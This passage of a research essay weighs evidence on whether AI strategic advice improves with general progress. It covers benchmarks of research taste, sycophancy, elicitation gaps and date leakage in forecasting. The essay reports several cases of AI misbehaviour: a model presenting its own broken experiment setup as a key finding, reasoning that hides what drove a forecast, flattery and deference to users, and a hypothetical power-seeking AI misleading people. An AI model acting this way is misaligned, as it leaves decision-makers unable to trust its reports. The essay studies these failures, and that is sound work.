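Finnveden separated "understanding", which includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from "building", which includes coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He saw four main differences between them, and accepted that each has exceptions. These are easy to find:

- **Feedback.** Builders usually find out sooner whether something works. But a forecaster of next month's inflation learns the answer within weeks, while the designers of a nuclear waste store may never learn whether it lasts.
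- **Mathematics.** Precise mathematical models are usually easier to make, and more useful, in building. But economists use them to design auctions of radio spectrum, and drug developers still rely heavily on trial and error.
- **Modularity.** An engineer can often work on one part alone, while an analyst has to combine messy evidence from many fields. But a hospital's records system has to fit the law, medical practice and the habits of its staff, and an analyst can predict many elections fairly well from polls alone.
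- **Politics.** Understanding more often requires people to correct for political bias. But few people have a political stake in a hurricane's track, and many have one in nuclear power.

Forecasting helps to show which of these differences matters most. AI systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters on short-range questions about elections and wars, even though these questions are political and require messy evidence from many fields. Forecasts, like code, can be scored. If a lack of feedback is the main obstacle, we should expect AI to do well at any kind of judgment that someone can score and to be less reliable elsewhere, even on subjects that look similar.

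Games support this up to a point. *Slay the Spire* is a strategy video game in which players build a deck of cards and must plan far ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20 per cent, compared with an estimated 85 per cent for top human players. Every game ends in a clear win or loss, so a clear result evidently doesn't bring a model up to expert level straight away.

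### What a lag could mean

People who say that strategic judgment lags may mean that it doesn't improve with general progress, that it improves more slowly than coding, or that it improves but nobody can tell. If judgment doesn't improve, the first premise of the redundancy objection is false. If it improves more slowly, that premise can still be true, but the tools are less likely to arrive in time. If it improves but nobody can tell, good advice may be available during crunch time, but a board would have no sound reason to trust it over bad advice.

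Researchers could measure whether judgment improves, and how fast, by giving successive models the same strategic tasks and having experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They could then compare the trend with the same models' progress in coding.

Expert grades alone can't show whether models' judgment is improving in ways the experts miss. To test this, researchers need problems whose outcomes they can check but the graders don't know. For example, experts could rate several plans for a simulated civilisation before anyone plays them out. If newer models' plans won more often but were rated no higher, judgment would be improving without the experts noticing. It would be more worrying if ratings rose but results didn't improve, because training models on approval could produce that pattern.

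Hardly anyone has tested AI advice on real policy or strategy against outcomes, or against the judgments of experts who don't know its source. Most of the available evidence comes from research, which, like policy and strategy, requires people to choose what to do and interpret the results.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, has tested whether models can do its staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

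Epoch graded the AI models' work against the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Only a score of 100 would justify handing over a task. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones.

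The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, a conclusion that would have been wrong even if all the code had worked perfectly.

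Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. Two Claude models, however, analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any plan to have models grade strategic advice.

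This is good evidence that judgment lags behind coding, but it doesn't show that judgment is improving slowly. The best score rose by 17 points between the two rounds, although the tasks may not have been strictly comparable. Epoch has also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test and partly automated it, because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try.

The gap between the two leading models in November is harder to reconcile with the redundancy objection. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on real work. An official who chose an adviser by general scores could easily have chosen the worse one.

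The test is limited evidence about strategy. Some criteria concern Epoch's house style. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one. The models also got no comments on a first draft, whereas new employees would.

### TasteVal

The best evidence against a lag comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for research taste, the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It covers the last two skills with eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts.

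A model acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours on one advanced chip or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

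Jaffe and Sherburn scored taste by how much computation it saves. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that this improvement may be a by-product of general progress, as the redundancy objection predicts, because the companies may not yet be training for taste directly.

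A board would probably care more about Jaffe and Sherburn's measure that ignores the computation used and compares only the final results. On that measure, the models' scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Someone who needs the best possible answer to one question benefits more from a better answer than from getting an equally good one sooner.

TasteVal's problems also end in a score. Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to be easy to verify, and scoring an entry typically takes under ten minutes. After each experiment, the researcher sees how well its latest solution did on practice data similar to the final test, so it can drop an idea that lowers the score. A government can't test 30 versions of a licensing rule this way and keep the best one.

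Jaffe and Sherburn checked how much the score matters by hiding it on four of the problems. The models no longer had the practice data or any results on it, and were told only that a hidden score existed.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score roughly halved the multiplier. If the multiplier doubles every three months, that is a lag of only about three months for Opus 5.0. The newer model was about eight times as good as the older one with the score and about nine times as good without it, so there is no sign that progress is slower when the score is hidden. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts they were measured against had seen the score.

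If this result carried over to strategy, it would strongly support the redundancy objection. I doubt it carries over completely, because the models replaced the missing score with one of their own. In almost every run they built their own test data, and Opus 5.0 often found public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden ones. An adviser on AI licensing has no public dataset of past licensing regimes to test its advice on.

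Such an adviser has to predict what a policy will do before anyone tries it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a similar skill by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of them and the results of earlier experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between naively guessing that the next score will equal the last and making the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90 per cent of the gap around October 2030. So models are getting better at predicting results, but much more slowly than at finding good solutions by experiment.

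They were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than chance. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake at Epoch, and an adviser who made it could easily treat one country's lucky year as proof that its policy worked.

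The lack of a score can't be the whole explanation for the lag. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Progress was measurable, and the models used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments, but their best efforts achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's gains. Better feedback might not be enough when the right strategy is one that nobody has thought of, as it may be during crunch time.

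### When experts have to supply the score

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to strategic judgment in *TASTE*. They asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, a question where the only available standard is the opinion of experienced researchers. Human experts agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, scored 60 per cent at its highest reasoning effort and 48 per cent at its lowest. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with only 92 pairs in the benchmark, chance could shift a score by about 10 points either way, so the highest score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

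The experts' answers needed a lot of work before they could serve as a standard. The experts scored the proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which the experts felt strongly confident. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the experts had agreed beyond chance only after this discussion, which the models didn't get. The reply accepted both points but argued that raising a model's reasoning effort was a more principled way to let it think further.

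The objection makes the models' deficit less striking, and it also shows how hard it would be to train a strategic adviser on ratings. If experts' first impressions agree no better than chance, a company that buys thousands of quick ratings gets mostly noise. Experts agree more after discussion, but some of that agreement may come from one persuasive colleague.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, used institutions' past decisions as the standard for good judgment. Eleven frontier models barely beat chance at judging pitches for management research. Language models trained on journals' publication decisions did much better, and the paper reports that they showed a kind of judgment that both the frontier models and human experts lacked. This favours deliberate work on the skill, since general progress had not produced it by March 2026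 and a small team could train for it. But a model that predicts what editors will publish may have learned what editors like, and editors can be wrong about which research matters.

Evaluators of new models have begun to include such tasks. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Two months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were improving on both hard-to-score tasks and tasks with checkable answers, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. Together with Epoch's results, this makes it very unlikely that judgment has stopped improving. It is still unclear whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding, because nobody has a trend for strategic advice to compare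 with the one for software.

### Errors that nobody notices

Forethought's greatest concerns about these tools are misplaced trust that becomes hard to undo and what it calls epistemic misalignment, where people rely on a powerful tool that steers them away from the truth in ways they can't detect. Epistemic misalignment is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. The danger is greatest when the training method works well enough to produce a strong tool but points it slightly in the wrong direction, since a weak tool would convince fewer people.

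Forethought expects little of this in forecasting, where people can check a tool's predictions against outcomes, at least over short periods. It worries most about conceptual research, because people are bad at telling whether an argument has clarified a question or merely satisfied them. If an AI system helped persuade humanity that digital minds are conscious when they aren't, people might give vast resources to beings with no experiences. The opposite error could lead people to mistreat enormous numbers of conscious digital minds. No later event would reveal either mistake. An AI system that wanted power would have a further reason to mislead people on the questions they couldn't check.

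If other AI systems check the advice, their judgment needs checking too. Suppose the first grader slightly favours confident answers. The model it trains will be slightly overconfident, and when that model becomes the next grader, it will treat that overconfidence as normal. Human raters could stop the bias from being passed on, but they become relatively more expensive as AI takes over the rest of development.

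The best counterargument is that good sense may transfer from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. A model that has learned to test its assumptions and look for contradictions while debugging could do the same when analyzing a policy. Models also learn something about politics and strategy in pretraining, before anyone rates their answers. Forethought accepts that most tools can become useful by relying on models' "generally sensible judgements", and expects the lack of ground truth to matter mainly when developers try to make the tools excellent. Finnveden cited an early test in which models were significantly better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones.

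I find this reply fairly convincing for a tool that only has to beat a hunch and a hurried memo. Opus 5.0's results with the score hidden suggest that some transfer happens. But the reply is about models whose good judgment is a by-product of other training, and it is much less reassuring about a model that a company has trained heavily on users' approval of its strategic advice. Such a model could give worse advice than the general model it started from and still get better reviews, so a charity that built one would need evidence beyond user satisfaction to show that it had helped.

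Finnveden suggested a test that doesn't depend on whether people approve of an AI system's answers. Researchers would have people discuss a topic with the system and then answer questions about related topics. If they did worse than people who hadn't talked to it, the system might be systematically misleading them. The test works only where researchers already know the answers, so a board would still have to assume that a system that informs people well about past regulations will also inform them well about a regulation that nobody has tried.

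## Do models know more than their ordinary answers show?

Even if models' judgment improves with every generation, the people who consult them may see little of the improvement. The elicitation gap measures how far the redundancy objection's second premise, that ordinary use shows what a model can do, is from the truth. For one model on one task,

elicitation gap = score with the best known elicitation − score in ordinary use

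where elicitation means any prompt, setting, scaffold or further training that gets more out of the model. If a model answers 60 per cent of a set of questions correctly when someone simply asks, and 75 per cent when it searches first and takes a vote over five answers, the gap is 15 points. Any measured gap is a minimum, because somebody may yet find a better way to ask. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one way of testing it, unless it also describes the elicitation.

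### Three reasons for a poor answer

Suppose a board asks an assistant whether rival companies would join a pause in training, and gets a confident and badly reasoned yes. This could have happened for three reasons:

- The model lacks the ability, and no prompt or scaffold would have produced a better answer.
- The model has the ability but didn't express it. A differently worded question or a higher reasoning setting would have been enough.
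- The model can express the ability only inside a scaffold, for instance one that finds recent news and runs the question several times, and the board doesn't have one.

If the model lacks the ability, the board needs a better model, which according to the objection is on its way. If the model has the ability but doesn't show it, bringing it out often takes little effort, but only people who know they need to will do it. If the scaffold is missing, somebody has to build it.

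Unexpressed ability is easiest to see with simple facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) scored possible answers from three models' internal states, and these scores revealed more knowledge than the best scores based on the models' outputs, with an average relative gap of 40 per cent. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that frontier models have stored nearly all of them but often fail to recall them. Letting a model reason before it answered recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts it had stored but couldn't produce directly. This favours the objection, since companies made such reasoning a standard feature for their own purposes.

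### Reading a forecaster's internals

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) looked for better forecasts inside models than the ones in their answers. It mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while it processes text. The probe is a small classifier that estimates how likely the model's answer is to prove correct, and it leaves the model unchanged.

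They then measured calibration error. They grouped the forecasts by confidence, took the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that came true, and averaged the gaps, so perfect calibration would score zero.

| Model | Error of stated confidence | Error of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

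Eternis-Forecaster was right 70 per cent of the time when it gave its answer a 93 per cent chance, and only 44 per cent of the time when it gave its answer a 75 per cent chance.

Better calibration doesn't always mean that the internals contain more knowledge. If you pick one correct and one incorrect Eternis forecast at random, the probe gives the correct one the higher probability about 76 per cent of the time, and the model's stated confidence does just as well. The probe only corrects the scale, and someone with a good record of the model's past forecasts could probably do much the same by noting that when it states 93 per cent confidence, it is right 70 per cent of the time. GLM-4.5-Air is a stronger case of hidden knowledge. Its probe ranks the correct forecast higher 78 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for its stated confidence.

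The same paper also has evidence of missing ability. Sarfati and colleagues had a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning. On 67 per cent of questions, its immediate answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's candidate answers, which they call genuine ignorance.

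The small model was right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33 per cent of the time when they didn't. Some of the questions in the first group were probably easier anyway, because the press had already reported the likely outcome. Still, the difference is so large that I expect better searching to improve forecasts far more than reading the model's internals would.

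Reading the reasoning that comes with a forecast may not be enough for a board to spot a bad one. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from a model's prompt. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation. The reasoning was much more transparent about false articles that the researchers had planted. On 81 per cent of questions, the model treated the article as true and cited it. A reader would usually have seen where the false claim came from, but would have had to check the source to learn that it was false.

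The leading companies keep their models' weights private, so their customers can't train probes on them. Only the developer can close this part of the gap, except in models that anyone can download.

### How training on approval can hide an ability

Post-training on users' approval can make an ability much less likely to appear without removing it. A pretrained model can produce both candid and flattering replies. Suppose it gives three candid replies for every two flattering ones, and training on approval multiplies the odds of flattery by nine. The ratio of candid to flattering replies becomes 3:18, so the model is candid one time in seven. It can still write the candid reply, and a prompt that shifted the odds back would restore the old behaviour.

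Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested whether approval pushes in this direction. They took 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets of the kind developers use in post-training, which mark one reply as preferred over another. People chose the preferred reply for most of the requests, and an AI model chose it for some. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more hedging, but they were no more likely to accept a user's questionable assumptions. Models also accept such assumptions much more often than people do, so approval explains only some of the behaviour.

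Post-training also changes the probabilities that models state. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) compared eleven base models, which had only been through pretraining, with their post-trained chat versions. It asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 situations. The two answers should add up to 100, and a model's score is the amount by which they exceed it. Post-training raised the scores of all four Llama models by 15 to 41 points and lowered those of all five Qwen models by 6 to 16.

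Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimism, but I think it shows only that a model's forecasts of success and failure contradict each other. A model that gives success a 70 per cent chance and failure a 50 per cent chance scores +20. If the true chance of success is 50 per cent, the model has overrated success, and if it is 70 per cent, the model has overrated failure.

It is still a useful measure of consistency. Post-training moved five of the eleven models closer to zero, which would be perfect consistency, and six further away. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, while Llama-3.1-8B went from +1.9 to +21.9. A few of these comparisons are less reliable because the base model often failed to answer in the required format. When the description included the actual probability, the chat models repeated it without bias. The contradictions therefore arise when a model has to work out a number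 for itself, as it usually must when someone asks about a pause or a licensing rule.

### Questions that leave things out

Someone who asks "Should we pause?" hasn't said for how long, what the company is worried about or what it would do with the time. A good adviser would ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask for missing details, using real requests to a commercial assistant. They chose complete requests and removed information from them, so they knew exactly what was missing. A simulated user supplied the missing details only when the model asked the right question.

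None of the seven models Zhang and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in more than 11 per cent of cases, and larger models were not consistently better. They attribute the low rates to post-training that rewards direct answers. A single prompt encouraging questions raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 1.6 per cent to 38.4 per cent on requests with an unclear purpose. They take this as proof that the model already had the ability and that training had suppressed it.

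The same prompt also made the model ask questions about 42.8 per cent of the requests where nothing was missing. It had become more likely to ask, but no better at telling when it should. Its final answers covered only slightly more of what the user wanted, scoring 0.52 out of 1 instead of 0.49.

Training worked much better. After Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on material built from 4,680 requests, it asked clarifying questions about 88.4 per cent of the vague requests and only 5.2 per cent of the complete ones, and its answers scored 0.64. This is good evidence that deliberate work is worthwhile, since making models larger had not produced the skill and a fairly small project did. However, a large company could copy the method in its next round of post-training. The test also relied on a simulated user who was more patient than most directors.

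### Agreement on demand

Sycophancy is the best-studied way that models withhold a better answer when giving advice. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models protect a user's "face", the self-image the user wants to keep. When users asked for general advice or described their own clear wrongdoing, 11 models did this 45 percentage points more than people did. The researchers also described the same moral conflict to each model from each side, and in 48 per cent of cases the model told both parties that they weren't in the wrong. Two directors who disagreed about a pause might likewise both get the same assistant's support, although most of the conflicts tested were between friends, partners and relatives.

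*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) is closer to what a board needs, because it tests factual claims. It uses 349 claims and 32 prompts about each, some sceptical and some credulous, all meant to contain no new evidence. Other models estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability) against the user's. At 0 the user's opinion makes no difference to the reply, and at 20 the reply's log-odds shift a fifth as much as the user's.

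Suppose a model gives a claim a 50 per cent probability when the user is undecided. If the user instead sounds 90 per cent sure that the claim is true, GLM-5.2, which scores 28, would probably give it about 65 per cent. Claude Fable 5, which scores 1, would stay close to 50 per cent.

All 18 models deferred more when the user set a task instead of discussing the claim. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who says a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. They counted only tasks like this, where the user would want to know about a mistake. GLM-5.2's score rose to 70 and Fable 5's to 19, which correspond to 82 and 60 per cent in the example above. So an official who asks whether licensing will drive AI training abroad is more likely to hear that it might not than one who asks for a memo on why it will.

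A low score doesn't prove good judgment, since a model that ignored every argument would also score low. The scores depend somewhat on which models do the judging, but the rankings hardly change.

Botas and colleagues reached the models through programming interfaces (APIs), as most researchers do, whereas most people use an app or website. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the two kinds of access by applying ELEPHANT's measures to stories of personal conflict. ChatGPT was sycophantic in 81.6 per cent of cases in the consumer version and 63.6 per cent through the API, Claude in 63.8 and 45.4 per cent, and Gemini in 57.4 and 47.1 per cent. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the consumer version, at 60.5 per cent, than through the API, at 68.3 per cent.

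This is a very direct test of the second premise. For three of the four products, ordinary users got the more flattering version. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which feature of the apps caused this. They also point out that some of what they counted, such as gentle criticism, may be appropriate for a personal problem.

### Fixes that work, and some that don't

People can avoid much of this by rewording their prompts, if they know how. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the same content to three models as questions and as statements. Replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy, and replies became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain. Having a model turn the statement into a question before answering worked much better than telling it not to be sycophantic. Unfortunately, directors who are already convinced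 are the least likely to ask open questions.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to state what they assumed the user wanted. When users requested personal advice, the most common two-word phrase in the replies was "seeking validation". For questions worded to invite reassurance, people expected comfort or encouragement from an AI system 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent from another person.

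The team then found directions in two Llama models' activations that corresponded to such assumptions, and shifted the activations along those directions as the models wrote. This technique, called steering, reduced sycophancy in personal advice with little loss of quality. It had only weak effects when users made factual mistakes, perhaps because steering can't supply knowledge that a model lacks.

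Other plausible fixes have helped little. In the 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues added a request for direct advice, even if critical, and GPT-4o's accuracy in judging who was at fault rose only from 72 to 75 per cent. None of the methods they tried improved on the unaltered Claude or Gemini. When they told GPT-4o to challenge users' assumptions, it did so more often but superficially.

Another popular idea is to ask for several estimates, because averaging a person's repeated guesses often improves accuracy. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five weighted estimates in one reply. In one example, the model had to estimate the probability that a keen birdwatcher who spends his weekends hiking is a lorry driver and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2 per cent, and its five estimates ranged from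 0.5 to 5 per cent, with an average of 1.9.

Jhang confirmed 11 of 45 preregistered predictions about the format's effects, on models that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance as large enough to matter, and it was an increase in error. In a follow-up, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already written made almost no difference, so asking for the weights apparently caused the harm.

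The tests were textbook probability puzzles and psychology experiments, and the result isn't evidence against forecasting bots that combine several runs, because separate runs don't influence each other the way five numbers in one reply do. A reply with five weighted estimates looks more careful, so a user could easily miss this distinction, choose the wrong version and never find out.

### Are the gaps closing?

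Companies have good reasons to close these gaps themselves. A better system prompt or another round of post-training costs far less than pretraining a new model, and it improves the product for every customer. But companies also have commercial reasons to please users, which work against closing the gaps. UK AISI found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suggested that developers may have trained the newer models to be less sycophantic.

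The Pander Scores allow a comparison across successive models:

| Models, older to newer | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, 4.20, 4.6 | 35, 19, 14 | 84, 69, 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.7 Flash | 26, 23, 16 | 70, 69, 65 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 14, 7 | 32, 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5 | −3, 1 | 17, 19 |

Three of the four model families have become less deferential in conversation, and the fourth, Claude, already showed almost no deference. Progress on tasks is less consistent. Grok's score has fallen by more than half, but Gemini's has barely changed and Claude's hasn't improved. The models in each row are not always the same size or price, so some of the differences may not be due to age.

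This gives the objection some support because it shows that ordinary answers are getting better, but the gap between them and the model's best answers could still be growing. If a model's ordinary score rises from 60 to 70 while its best score rises from 75 to 90, ordinary users are better off, but the gap has grown from 15 points to 20.

Evidence on whether the gap is shrinking is mixed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models recognise acceptable answers with how well they list them. On one kind of problem the difference was 26 points for GPT-5.1 and only 8 for the newer Claude Opus 4.8, but both still had a large gap on code. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that the gap between how well base models follow grammar and how well they answer questions about it fell from 47 points in the smallest Gemma 3 model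 to 7 in the largest. However, post-trained models still had such a gap, and the comparison was between model sizes rather than generations. Size made no consistent difference to whether models asked about missing information. In forecasting the gap may well have widened, since the best simple Metaculus bot fell from the top of the rankings in 2025 as other people's scaffolds got more out of the models.

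So we can't tell from the evidence whether the gap is closing for the kinds of reasoning a board would need. To find out, researchers would have to give several generations of models the same questions twice, once through the ordinary app and once with the same budget for improving each model's answers. Forecasting questions would work well because they can be scored, but all the models would have to answer at the same time, so that the newer ones couldn't draw on later news. The test needs older models, so researchers have a reason to start before companies retire them.

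## What is needed besides a better model?

Better prompts and further training can bring out knowledge a model already has, but they can't supply a company's incident logs or a record of how the model's past advice turned out. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list several things an AI application needs from outside the model, including data for the task, ways to grade performance, interfaces and privacy protections.

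The third premise of the redundancy objection is that markets or automated development will fill such gaps. How fast they can do so depends on whether an input needs labour, which AI agents can supply in bulk, or calendar time spent waiting for events or for other people.

| Input | What more AI labour can do | Does it also take calendar time? |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Design, build and test many versions at once | Hardly any, beyond letting real users try them |
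| Task data | Collect and clean whatever people have written down | Yes, if nobody has recorded it yet |
| Evaluations | Write questions and grade the answers | Yes, if the outcomes lie in the future |
| Private or local information | Sort and summarise the files | Only as long as the owner takes to agree, which may be for ever |
| Record of past performance | Test methods on past events | Yes, a year for every one-year forecast |

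Task data is the clearest example of something a better model may not supply. Forethought suggests that people who want to automate a kind of research could start recording researchers' internal discussions now, because this data is collected at human speed and extra AI labour may not speed it up much. If nobody records the discussions that lead a board to decide on a pause in 2026, they can't be recovered in 2028, however much computing power is available.

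A reasoning tool's access to private information depends on consent. A company's board can give the tool the company's logs in an afternoon, but a regulator may need a new law to see them, and neither can read a rival's plans.

### A model that has not seen the outcome

Evaluations of long-range forecasting look hopeless at first, since a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score. In his article for Forethought, Finnveden proposed avoiding the wait with "past-casting", which could work like this:

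1. Train a model only on text written before 2014.
2. Have it forecast the following ten years in several ways, for instance by starting from base rates or from historical analogies.
3. Score the forecasts immediately, because the outcomes are known.
4. Use the most successful method with a current model to forecast the next ten years.

Telling a current model to ignore everything after 2013 would be much cheaper, but a similar instruction only partly worked when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on nine models and 477 questions in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. The models did better on events they had read about in training than on later ones, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48 per cent of that advantage.

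Easier questions are unlikely to explain why models score better on events their training data covers. On the same questions about the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data ended that September. On events that neither model's training data covered, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned anything after the cutoff, so a reader would not have noticed the leak.

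Researchers can also use events that happened after a model's training data ended, but that gives them only a few months of questions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of dated news and questions for training and testing forecasters, begins its test period on 1 March 2026, two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends.

### Why dating text is hard

If a developer mislabels a new document as old, the model may learn about events after its cutoff date. The opposite error does much less damage, because the model only loses a little training text.

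In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore dated web pages by when a crawler copied them. A page copied in 2015 may be from the 1990s, but it can't contain anything written after 2015. They trained twelve models this way, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024.

Developers have to trust library records for the dates of text from before the web. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that their model had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The catalogue had dated some long-running journals by their first issue, so later volumes had passed the date filter.

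*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes other ways that later information can leak into talkie, a model meant to contain nothing from after 1930. Old books can include later introductions and footnotes. Conventional software for reading scanned pages makes so many errors that training on its transcriptions is only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human ones. Modern AI systems read the scans more accurately, but sometimes insert modern facts. Despite filtering, information about the United Nations and the division of Germany still got into talkie.

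Information can also leak in after pretraining, because the examples used to teach a model to answer questions usually come from people who know what happened later or from models trained on later text. Yan's and Luo's teams both addressed this by restricting the answers to words from a source document of the right period, plus common function words.

Searching the web during a test can also reveal the outcome. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 41 per cent of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, and Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. On a subset of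 the questions, a model's Brier score improved from 0.24 with leak-free pages to 0.11 with pages that had serious leaks, which anyone who trusted the date filter would have mistaken for forecasting skill.

Better filters help a lot. In *OracleProto* (2026), only 1.37 per cent of the search results that passed the filter stated a fact from after the cutoff. But forecasters read many results, and if leaks were independent, one that read 50 would have about an even chance of seeing at least one such fact. Often that fact would not settle the question.

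### Why the choice comes before the training run

A developer can't remove what a finished model learned from the last ten years of text, because training has mixed it into the same weights as everything else. Anyone who wants a model that knows nothing after a certain date therefore has to pretrain one. But a single training run can produce a series of such models if the developer adds text in date order and saves a copy at each cutoff. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series made this way, with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024.

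Finnveden thought companies would be reluctant to train an expensive model on text in chronological order until smaller trials had shown that this did no harm. For example, developers often train on the same text more than once, and it is unclear when to repeat older text if the model must finish with it before seeing anything newer.

The small trals now exist, and their models were quick to train. Each of Yan and colleagues' models took about 2,000 hours on one A100 chip, so a hundred chips could train one in a day. But the models are weak. On easy school science questions, Luo and colleagues' model scored 43 per cent, compared with 77 for a modern model about half its size. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on historical text were the best at recognising which answers fitted a period, but far behind commercial models at writing such answers.

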